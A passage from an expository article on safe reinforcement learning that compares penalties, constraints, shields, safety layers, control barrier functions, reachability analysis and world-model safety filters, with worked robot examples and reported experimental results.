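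This is still a poor result for the multiplier. Marchesini and colleagues set its budget to the average cost of the robot with the collision penalty, so a policy like that robot's should have been roughly within budget. Training with the multiplier evidently did not produce one. A designer could try putting the rules in a constraint instead, but Marchesini and colleagues point out that constrained methods usually learn to predict future costs, and a cost based on the policy's own choices changes whenever the policy does.

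In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) use a penalty equal to a fixed weight times the excess over the budget. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism. Zhang, Shen and colleagues put the penalty in the objective that the algorithm optimises at each update instead of in the reward for each step, so the algorithm can calculate it from the average over a whole batch.

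Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty gives the same solutions as the constraint if its weight is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. A penalty with a sharp corner at the budget, like theirs, can match the constraint with a finite weight. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity.

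In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a smaller safe region, with a cost limit of 50. Their penalty method earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46. PPO with a multiplier earned 190 at a cost of 28, leaving almost half the limit unused. On a task where a robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, the penalty method earned about 30% more reward than PPO with a multiplier, but its average cost of 0.51 slightly exceeded the limit of 0.5.

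Jiang and colleagues penalize only runs that exceed the budget. They add the cost so far to the state, so the agent knows how much of the budget it has left. A Lagrangian method would penalize every broken plate, even in a run that stayed within its limit. In a grid with pits, two agents trained with Jiang and colleagues' method met the budget after about 1,000 episodes. Two other constrained methods did not meet it, but the comparison did not include a Lagrangian method. Jiang and colleagues also lower the penalty weight during training when recent runs have all stayed within budget, and they acknowledge that its starting value and minimum may need tuning for each environment.

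Zhang's and Jiang's methods still require the designer to state a budget. Their results are evidence that a multiplier may not be the best way to enforce a budget, not that designers should go back to guessing weights. Only Marchesini and colleagues do without a budget, relying instead on detailed knowledge of what makes a robot's movements dangerous.

### When a penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues favour constraints but also give arguments for penalties. They already recommend penalties for soft preferences and proxies, and they note that a fixed penalty is simple, works with familiar training software and needs no extra machinery for multipliers. Moderate tuning gives an acceptable result in many applications, and a team may reasonably prefer a method it knows unless the requirement is non-negotiable.

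Ramirez and colleagues also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Training may oscillate, and the usual remedies have their own settings to tune. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a four-legged robot trained with a constrained method still violated its constraints about 300 times in 1,000 episodes. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalised problem is just as noisy, and that the difficulty then moves to choosing the weight.

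A model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data, but penalties don't prevent this any better.

For most designers, the choice between penalties and constraints probably depends on how many conditions there are and how much they conflict with the task. A Lagrangian method is unnecessary for the marker in the Arena, where every weight met the condition and many also led to good navigation. With several conflicting conditions, guessing weights soon becomes impractical. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), similarly concludes that no single method of specifying rewards suits every application.

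### Conditions outside the experiment

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew every condition in advance and could measure it. A computer can easily count lava, collisions and inactive connections. The experiments therefore test how well each approach deals with misweighted conditions, but not whether either would protect something the designer forgot.

In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding hazardous areas and pillars, each with its own limit. When the researchers imposed only the limit on hazards, the robot met it but exceeded the limit on pillar collisions. When they imposed only the limit on pillars, it exceeded the limit on hazards. With both limits in place, it met both but received less reward. Constraining one kind of damage did not reliably prevent the other, even though both involve a robot running into things it should avoid.

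The rules that Marchesini and colleagues wrote also missed some situations in which collisions happened, so they had the algorithm add a rule after each collision that barred the robot from repeating that action in similar situations. This works because the simulator reports every collision. If nobody had thought to count collisions, the algorithm could not have detected that a rule was missing.

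## Shielding: blocking actions that would break a condition

In the previous section's experiments, agents learned about lava and obstacles by running into them. A shield can prevent such accidents from the first step of training, but someone has to supply the information about hazards that the agent would otherwise learn from the accidents.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues set out the best-known method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute the shield before training from a written condition and a rough model of the environment.

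### From a written condition to a game

The designer writes the condition in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". The condition on the vase is simply

G(not broken)

Conditions can also refer to the order of events. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve fills a hot-water tank and wears out if it switches too often, so once it closes it has to stay closed for three seconds:

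G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it is also closed in the two seconds after that.

The method works for safety conditions, which are conditions whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. For example, "the vase never breaks" is a safety condition, but "the robot eventually delivers the box" isn't, because no matter how much time has passed, the robot could still deliver the box later. Adding a 30-minute deadline would turn the delivery condition into a safety condition.

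Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads each observation and action and tracks whatever matters for the condition. For the vase, the automaton needs only two states, "nothing broken yet" and "error". For the valve, it also has to record how recently the valve switched.

An automaton can recognise a violation but can't predict one, so the designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model that lists what could happen after each action. The abstraction doesn't need probabilities or details that don't affect the condition, but it has to include everything the real environment might do that could affect it. The abstraction of the tank records that up to 1 litre flows out each second and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn about.

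The automaton and the abstraction together define a two-player safety game. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. The agent wins if the automaton never reaches its error state. Because the environment is modeled as an opponent, an agent that can win the game can avoid a violation whatever happens by chance.

An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the error state, which it marks as dangerous. It then marks every state where each of the agent's actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can always avoid a violation. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the winning region.

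The tank's game has 602 states. The tank holds 100 litres, but the finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in up to 2 litres a second, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to its 100-litre limit.

### A room with a wet floor

A small grid shows the whole calculation. The robot can move one square north, south, east or west, with north at the top.

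| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | dry | dry | wet | wet | vase |
| Lower row | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry |

On a dry square, the robot goes where it steers. When it tries to leave a wet square, it may slide one square east instead. If it enters the vase's square, the vase breaks.

The algorithm starts by marking upper E, the square with the vase. It then marks upper D, because any move there may slide the robot into the vase. Next it marks upper C, where any move could slide the robot into upper D. Upper B is dry and stays unmarked, because although a move east leads to upper C, the robot can also go west or south. Every square in the lower row has a safe move too, so the algorithm stops. The winning region is the seven dry squares.

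The shield therefore blocks four moves: east from upper B, and north from lower C, lower D and lower E. Only the move north from lower E breaks the vase at once. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the move east from upper B, because it does no damage and the vase is still two squares away. But after that move, the robot has no move that rules out a breakage, and if it slides twice in a row, it cannot save the vase.

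Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, the agent could no longer rule out a violation. How much the shield blocks therefore depends on the abstraction. Even if the robot slides only once in a million moves, the shield blocks the same four moves, and if the box has to go to upper D, the robot can never deliver it.

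### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed moves, which contains only east and west at lower C. A post-posed shield checks the agent's proposed move and replaces it if it is unsafe, for example by substituting east for north.

When a shield gives the agent a list of forbidden actions, the agent learns in an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions. An algorithm that would converge without a shield therefore still converges, provided the agent can also observe the shield's state. The algorithm must be able to accept such a list. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that PPO and deep Q-learning, another common training algorithm, have versions that can.

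A correcting shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but makes it less clear which action should get the credit. Suppose the agent at lower C proposes north, the shield substitutes east, and the robot earns a reward. The designer could penalise north, so the agent learns to avoid it without breaking anything. She could instead credit north with the reward, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing it.

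Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the robot carried out. In the benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), training on the executed action helped when the safety component moved the agent's action to the nearest safe one, but hurt when it substituted a different action. It may have hurt because the policy would rarely have chosen the substitute itself. Penalizing the agent for each correction gave the best results.

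Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picked the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties when the shield corrected it found the best path.

Shields often speed up learning, because the agent wastes less time on failed runs. In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. In the tank simulation, all agents found the best policy, with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

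Shielding doesn't always improve an agent's score. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing, but the agent scored about the same as without it. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield may even slow learning, since an agent can learn about its task by exploring unsafe states.

### Probabilistic shields

When some risk is unavoidable, or small enough to accept, a shield can use probabilities instead of the worst case. Suppose the robot slides one time in ten when it tries to leave a wet square. If it heads south from upper D, it breaks the vase with probability 0.1. From upper C, the probability is 0.01, because the robot would have to slide twice in a row.

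The probabilistic shield of Koenighofer and colleagues allows an action if the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next h steps is at most ε. With ε at 2% and h at 10, the robot may drive onto upper C but not steer from there to upper D. If it slides to upper D anyway, no move is within the limit, and the shield needs a fallback, such as the safest available move. The horizon h is finite because even a tiny risk at each step makes a violation almost certain in the long run.

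Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative rule. In each state, their shield allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ the risk of the safest available action

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, a robot on upper C may go south, at a risk of 1%, but not east, at a risk of 10%.

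This rule always leaves the agent at least one action. But if an available action carries no risk, any positive δ blocks every action that carries even a small risk. On the dry squares of this room, the relative shield therefore blocks the same moves as the worst-case shield. Jansen and colleagues lower δ temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

Neither rule limits the risk of a whole run, because both assume that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. With ε at 2%, the robot may cross upper C repeatedly at a risk of 1% each time, and after ten crossings the chance of a broken vase is almost 10%. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this downside. A shield could instead track the risks already taken, but this is harder to compute and restricts the agent even after a risk has passed without harm. It could also assume the worst about the agent's later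 choices, but this can leave the agent with no allowed action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that combines the agent's policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, instead of rejecting actions outright.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The player gained 10 points for each dot and another 500 for collecting them all, but lost 1 point at each step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

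| Maze | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked ten steps ahead, which wasn't far enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Even in the smallest maze, the shielded player lost 16% of its games. The learning algorithm was also simple and used only three features of the game, so the gap might be smaller with a better learner.

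In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. It succeeded in 16% of episodes without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the eight nearest.

Allowing a little risk can also help an agent learn. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would blow it off course. With no shield, it learned to take the shortest and riskiest route. With ε at zero, it flew all the way around the buildings. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between them but kept slightly farther away, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with ε at zero.

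### A safety layer for continuous actions

When an action is a speed or a force, a shield can't check every possible action because there are infinitely many. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a safety layer that changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible to keep a measured quantity within its limit.

Let c be the current value of that quantity, such as a temperature or a position, and C its limit. A small neural network looks at the state and predicts how much each part of the action will change the quantity. If g is the list of these predictions, the next value will be about c + g·a, where g·a multiplies each part of the action a by its prediction and adds up the results. The corrected action is

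a* = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g))

If the prediction is within the limit, λ is zero and the action doesn't change. Otherwise the formula moves the action to the nearest one that just meets the limit, an operation called projection. This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer calculates it at every step instead of learning it.

Suppose a robot must stay within the first 3 metres of a room because a vase stands just beyond. The robot is at 2.8 metres, and its proposed action is to move 0.5 metres forward and 0.3 metres left. Only the forward part affects how far into the room it goes, so g = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5 + 2.8 − 3 = 0.3. The corrected action is to move 0.2 metres forward and 0.3 metres left.

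With several limits, the formula is exact if at most one requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a robot among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

They tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, all inside a bounded area. In ten training runs per task, no agent with the layer crossed a boundary. They also tried penalties for coming close to the boundary, using six margins, but a significant share of episodes ended in violations with every margin. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

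The count of zero violations excludes the data used to train the prediction network. Dalal and colleagues collected that data from 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending an episode early whenever the ball or spaceship crossed a boundary. They expect that in a real data centre, a cautious backup controller would take over at a conservative limit instead.

The layer also predicts only one step ahead. In the room with the wet floor, it could let the robot drive onto upper C, because the vase would still be intact one step later. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to physical systems where a correction in one or a few steps is enough, and they set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for braking. They don't prove that this prevents every violation.

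### Larger and partly observed environments

A safety game grows quickly with the number of moving objects. Jansen and colleagues kept theirs manageable by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. A full model of one *Pac-Man* maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because it records which dots are left. The dots don't affect whether a ghost can catch the player, and the model without them has about 10¹² states. Even after further shortcuts, the shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute on one processor core. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

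A shield also has to identify the current state. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only screen images, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator. A real robot seldom has access to such exact data. If a shield can't distinguish lower B from lower C in the room with the wet floor, it can guarantee safety only by blocking north in both. Koenighofer and colleagues report that researchers have built cautious shields like this for non-trivial examples, though computing policies for partly observed environments is hard in general and sometimes impossible.

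*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shielding is well studied in theory but seldom applied, and offers software that adds shields to MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) extend shielding to requirements that involve time, such as recharging regularly or reaching a moving target by a deadline. They use control barrier functions, a tool from control theory, to enforce these requirements throughout learning, and tested the method in simulations.

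### What the guarantee covers

If the abstraction includes everything the environment can do and the agent starts in the winning region, a worst-case shield guarantees that no run violates the written condition. The guarantee covers only that condition, but it holds from the first step of training, regardless of how badly the agent has learned or which algorithm trains it.

A shield enforces only the condition written in its formula. If a lamp stands on lower D and the formula mentions only the vase, the shield doesn't stop the robot from knocking the lamp over. It makes this more likely, because it bars the robot from the upper row and leaves the lower row as the only way east. The lamp is probably missing from the abstraction as well, since designers keep abstractions small by leaving out whatever the formula doesn't need. To protect the lamp, the designer has to add it to both the formula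 and the abstraction, then compute a new shield.

The guarantee also depends on the abstraction being right. Alshiekh and colleagues count any event that the abstraction rules out as a win for the agent, because the agent has to succeed only in environments that match the abstraction. In the tank's game, such events lead to a state from which the agent can never lose, so the shield allows every action from then on. If 3 litres flowed in during one second, when the abstraction allows at most 2, the shield would stop protecting the tank.

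Even a correct abstraction doesn't help if the shield gets the wrong inputs. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of any state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the object ahead.

### Taking the shield away

A shielded agent may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a correcting shield has to stay on after training, however the designer assigns credit. Some unsafe proposals may remain in the final policy even if the designer penalises them, and they may well be part of the best policy if the designer credits them with the reward that the shield's substitute action earned. An agent at lower C could propose north on every run and have a perfect record because the shield always moves it east, but without the shield it would drive onto the wet floor on its first run.

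An agent that chooses from a list has a similar weakness. It has never tried north at lower C, so its network's estimate of north's value there is only a guess. Without the list, the agent may act on that guess.

Some caution may still carry over to the policy. In Dalal and colleagues' recordings of a spaceship during training, the safety layer intervened less often as the agent learned to steer away from the walls by itself. But the shields in these experiments stayed on, so the results don't show how the trained agents would behave without them.

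### Shields and average budgets

Unlike a shield, a budget on average cost permits some violations, and the agent usually commits more while it is learning to stay within the budget. Dalal and colleagues reject Constrained Policy Optimization for their purposes because it limits violations only on average, whereas a robot or a cooling system has to stay within its limits in every state it visits.

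But a budget can allow a small risk for the sake of its benefit. If the robot slides only once in a million moves, a budget of one in a thousand lets it deliver the box to upper D, which the worst-case shield never allows.

A budget also requires only a way to count accidents, not a model of how they happen. Suppose a cat sometimes pushes the robot into the vase, and the designer left the cat out of the abstraction. The shield will keep letting the robot pass close to the vase. A Lagrange multiplier rises with each broken vase, whatever the cause, so after several breakages the robot learns to stay farther away.

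## Constraints taken from physics and world models

The shield protected the vase but not the lamp, because nobody had included the lamp in the formula. A designer can protect objects she never thought of by limiting something that most accidents have in common. She could limit force, energy or temperature, or restrict the set of states that a machine may reach.

Limiting a 20-kilogram robot's kinetic energy to 2.5 joules keeps its speed at or below 0.5 metres per second, since kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. In a living room, this limit reduces the damage the robot would do by bumping into a vase, a lamp, a glass door or a cat, without the designer having to list any of them.

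This limit still misses collisions that the robot causes between other objects. If the robot gently nudges a one-kilogram vase off a shelf one metre high, the vase hits the floor with almost 10 joules, nearly all of which come from gravity. The designer could instead limit the energy of every collision that the robot causes, including those between other objects. To respect that limit, the robot needs a world model, which predicts how an action will affect the environment. Some world models consist of equations from physics, and others are neural networks trained on recordings.

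### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a physical limit into a test for every action. The designer writes a function h of the state that is positive while the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that each action must meet:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes under the action, and α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets closer to zero. With α = 1 per second, h may fall at a rate of up to 2 per second when it equals 2, but only up to 0.1 per second when it equals 0.1, so it never drops below zero. Some earlier versions didn't let h fall at all, which would stop a robot from moving closer to a vase. If noise or a modelling error pushes h below zero, the right-hand side becomes positive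 and the condition requires h to increase.

When a policy proposes an action u₀ that fails the test, a filter looks for the closest action u that passes:

minimise |u − u₀|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve quickly enough to correct the machine while it moves. With one condition and no limits on the action, the solution is the same kind of projection that Dalal and colleagues used in their safety layer.

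To see how this works, consider a robot driving straight towards a vase. Let D be the distance left, v the speed and u the acceleration. The distance alone won't work as h, because it falls at the rate v whatever the acceleration is at that moment, so the test would give no guidance on u. For a car that follows another car, Ames and colleagues use

h = D − τv

where τ is the smallest time gap the car should keep. The vase doesn't move, so h changes at the rate −v − τu, and the test allows any acceleration up to

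(α(D − τv) − v) / τ

The table shows this upper limit for a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with τ = 2 seconds and α = 1 per second.

| Distance to the vase | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 3 m | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 | −0.25 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | −0.5 m/s² |

If the policy proposes to keep a steady speed, the filter does nothing until the robot is 3 metres away. It then makes the robot brake, gently at first. Since h can't become negative, the speed can't exceed half the remaining distance per second, so the robot slows down as it approaches and doesn't touch the vase.

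All this assumes that the brakes are strong enough. If they can manage only 0.5 m/s², a robot travelling at 3 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop. At 6 metres from the vase, h is zero, so the robot still counts as safe, but the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the quadratic program may have no solution when safety conditions conflict with the limits of the motors.

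Ames and colleagues describe a way round this. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking as hard as possible, and defines h as the smallest margin the machine would reach if it started the manoeuvre now. With b as the strongest possible braking, the robot's function becomes

h = D − v²/(2b)

At 3 metres per second and 6 metres from the vase, h is now −3, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. At 1 metre per second, the robot may come as close as 1 metre, whereas the earlier function required 2. As long as h isn't negative, the emergency manoeuvre passes the test, so the filter always has an action to choose.

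### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the best manoeuvre for avoiding failure, so a person doesn't have to devise one. It also computes all the states from which the machine can no longer avoid failure.

The designer supplies a function ℓ(s) that is negative exactly when the machine has failed. For the robot and the vase, ℓ can be the distance between them. The computation then looks for a function V that satisfies

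V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will reach from s if it does everything it can to stay safe. If V(s) is negative, failure is certain, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The usual method starts with V = ℓ and applies the equation over and over, so that the danger spreads backwards from the failures, much as it did in the shield's safety game.

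The braking robot's best option is to brake fully, so V is D − v²/(2b), the same function as before. If the robot could also steer, V would be higher wherever swerving would save the vase, without anyone having to suggest it.

The computation can also allow for things the robot doesn't control. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the standard version as a game between the controller and a disturbance that always takes its worst possible value. If the robot's braking varies with the floor between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s², V is computed using 0.3. The robot then needs 1.67 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, instead of 1 metre.

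A controller that never lets V fall would be very cautious, so in practice a filter lets the policy act until V is close to zero, then switches to the safest action. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that reachability accounts for the future by construction, whereas barrier functions can be short-sighted.

The main difficulty is the size of the computation. With 100 values for each quantity, a state with three quantities needs a grid of a million points, and one with eight needs 10¹⁶. Researchers therefore often use reinforcement learning to approximate V, an approach that *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) traces to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019.

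V is also valid only for the conditions it was computed for, such as a single value of road friction. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) instead trained one function, for a car model with eight quantities, whose inputs also include the friction, the shape of the road's edges and the strength of the disturbance. They ran it on a full-sized vehicle close to its handling limit. When they compared three such functions under the same racing controller, lap times differed by only 3.1%.

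### Training in a learned model

Engineers have accurate equations for how cars and wheeled robots move, but not for pouring coffee or pulling a mug out of a full cupboard. For such tasks, an agent can learn a world model from recordings. One network, the encoder, compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The agent can then train on runs the model predicts, where collisions cause no damage.

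As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, built such an agent, called LAMBDA, for the constrained Markov decision process. It repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment (here, a simulator) and records images, rewards and costs.
2. The recordings train a world model that also predicts rewards and costs. Since many models fit the recordings about equally well, the algorithm draws a sample of several.
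3. For each sampled model, the algorithm imagines runs of the current policy and estimates their total reward and cost.
4. The algorithm keeps the highest of the reward estimates and the highest of the cost estimates, then improves the policy with an augmented Lagrangian.

The fourth step uses optimistic estimates of reward, so the agent tries actions that might earn more, and pessimistic estimates of cost. For example, five models might predict 10, 14, 18, 22 and 31 unsafe steps for the same policy. The average is 19, within a budget of 25, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 31, and makes the policy more careful. When As and colleagues used the average instead, the resulting policies were less safe and earned less reward.

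LAMBDA was tested on six Safety Gym tasks with only the robot's camera view as input. It was the only method that stayed within the safety budget in all six. It used one or two million real steps per task, while the methods without a world model trained for 10 million, or 100 million with the four-legged robot. LAMBDA made up for having fewer real steps by training on about 12 million steps simulated by its world model for every episode of 1,000 real ones.

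LAMBDA failed to learn the task of pushing a box to a goal, which As and colleagues attribute to how little the robot can see while pushing. It also had about as many unsafe contacts per training step as the older methods, although it probably had far fewer in total because it trained for fewer steps. The agent had to learn from real accidents which states were unsafe. As and colleagues suggest that an agent given this information in advance might learn to stay within the budget from imagined runs alone.

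*SafeDreamer* (2023) follows a similar loop, with a Lagrange multiplier. The agent can act using either its trained policy or a planner that searches for good actions in the world model. But when As and colleagues replaced LAMBDA's policy with a planner that looked only a short way ahead in the same world model, the results were considerably worse.

A learned model can also replace a shield's hand-written abstraction. In approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli proposed in 2023, the shield samples possible futures from a world model and switches to a backup policy if too many of them contain a violation.

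### Predicting a spill

Reachability can use a learned model too. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. A formula for how close the bag is to spilling would be very hard to write, partly because the cameras can't see all the sweets inside. So they labelled images in which sweets had already spilled and trained a classifier to recognise these failures from the latent state. The classifier's output serves as ℓ, and reinforcement learning on imagined runs approximates V.

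V can detect a failure before the classifier does. Once the arm has yanked up the bottom of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, although the cameras don't show a spill yet. In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been the wrong condition. In one unsafe run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

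Nakamura and colleagues compared a base policy on this task with no filter, with SQRL, and with the reachability filter. The policy's reward included a penalty for toppling a red block. SQRL, a filter from constrained reinforcement learning, estimates the probability of a future violation and overrides the policy when that probability exceeds a limit. The table shows how 50 runs of each approach ended.

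| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 10% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 5% | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 runs each, the difference between 28% and 20% is only four runs and could be due to chance. Lowering the risk limit from 10% to 5% had a much clearer effect, preventing three failures and leaving 33 more runs unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues concede that the penalty might also have done better with more tuning, though they had already tried a range of reward weights.

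They then tested the filter on a real arm. They deliberately trained one policy on bad demonstrations, in which a person lifted the bag from the wrong end with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still spilled something. Nearly all of those lost less than 5% of the sweets, whereas without the filter the policy often spilled about 85%. The filter didn't interfere with a well-trained policy.

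The training data included 150 recordings in which someone picked up the bag of Skittles and spilled them. Spills are easy to record, but nobody could collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring people.

### When planning exploits the model's errors

A policy that trains in a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, a problem As and colleagues warn about. This can happen even with a good model. Suppose a hundred routes through a room each carry a 5% chance of breaking the vase, and a model estimates each route's risk from 20 recorded runs of that route. By chance, about 36 of the routes will have no recorded breakages. A planner that searches for the safest route will choose one of these and predict no risk. The more routes it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model wrongly rates as safe.

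A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. Yu (2026) makes this point in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, and adds that errors can enter anywhere from the sensors to the execution of the action. A model might predict nearly every image correctly and still miss the few in which a vase starts to tip.

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too cautious or too lax. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model of a simulated car on recordings that contained no right turns. The resulting filter was too cautious, treating a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. A filter will be too lax if the recordings leave out a danger. For example, a model trained only on dry floors may predict that a robot can stop on a wet one.

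The encoder can also discard details that matter for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe state and an unsafe state can end up with the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. If the encoder drops a crack in a glass, no later step can recover it. Some designers therefore use the safety labels when they train the world model, or train a separate encoder on those labels, but both methods preserve only what somebody has labelled.

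The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Nakamura and colleagues switched to the safe policy when V fell to 0.4 in the block task and 0.3 on the real arm, although the theory allows waiting until V reaches zero. Planning for the worst disturbance has the same effect. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how barrier functions perform when the equations of motion are slightly wrong.

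Pessimistic estimates, such as LAMBDA's, widen the margin when the sampled models' cost estimates differ more, because the highest estimate is then further above the average. However, the method assumes that the true environment is among the models it could have drawn. If all five models were trained on recordings of dry floors, their estimates may be similar but all wrong for wet floors.

Conformal calibration sets the margin from test data. Suppose the designer collects 99 test situations and measures how much the model overestimated the true safety margin in each. She sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as her margin. In a new situation of the same kind, the model then has at most a 10% chance of overestimating by more than this. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a worse model leads to a larger margin.

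The condition "of the same kind" is hard to meet. Once a filter or a planner starts using the model, the robot goes to different places from those in the test data, and a planner may steer it toward places where the model's predictions are too optimistic. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies an adaptive version of the method to learned filters. Adaptive methods widen the margin after an error and narrow it again when predictions hold up. This works for small errors that the robot survives, but widening the margin after the vase has broken cannot undo the damage.

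### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Their proposal has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those predictions are
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
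- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone aren't enough, because testers can miss failures and the world changes after the tests.

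"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier. World models range from a black-box simulator, through models fully audited by experts, to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. A project can mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors rigorously and the people around them less rigorously.

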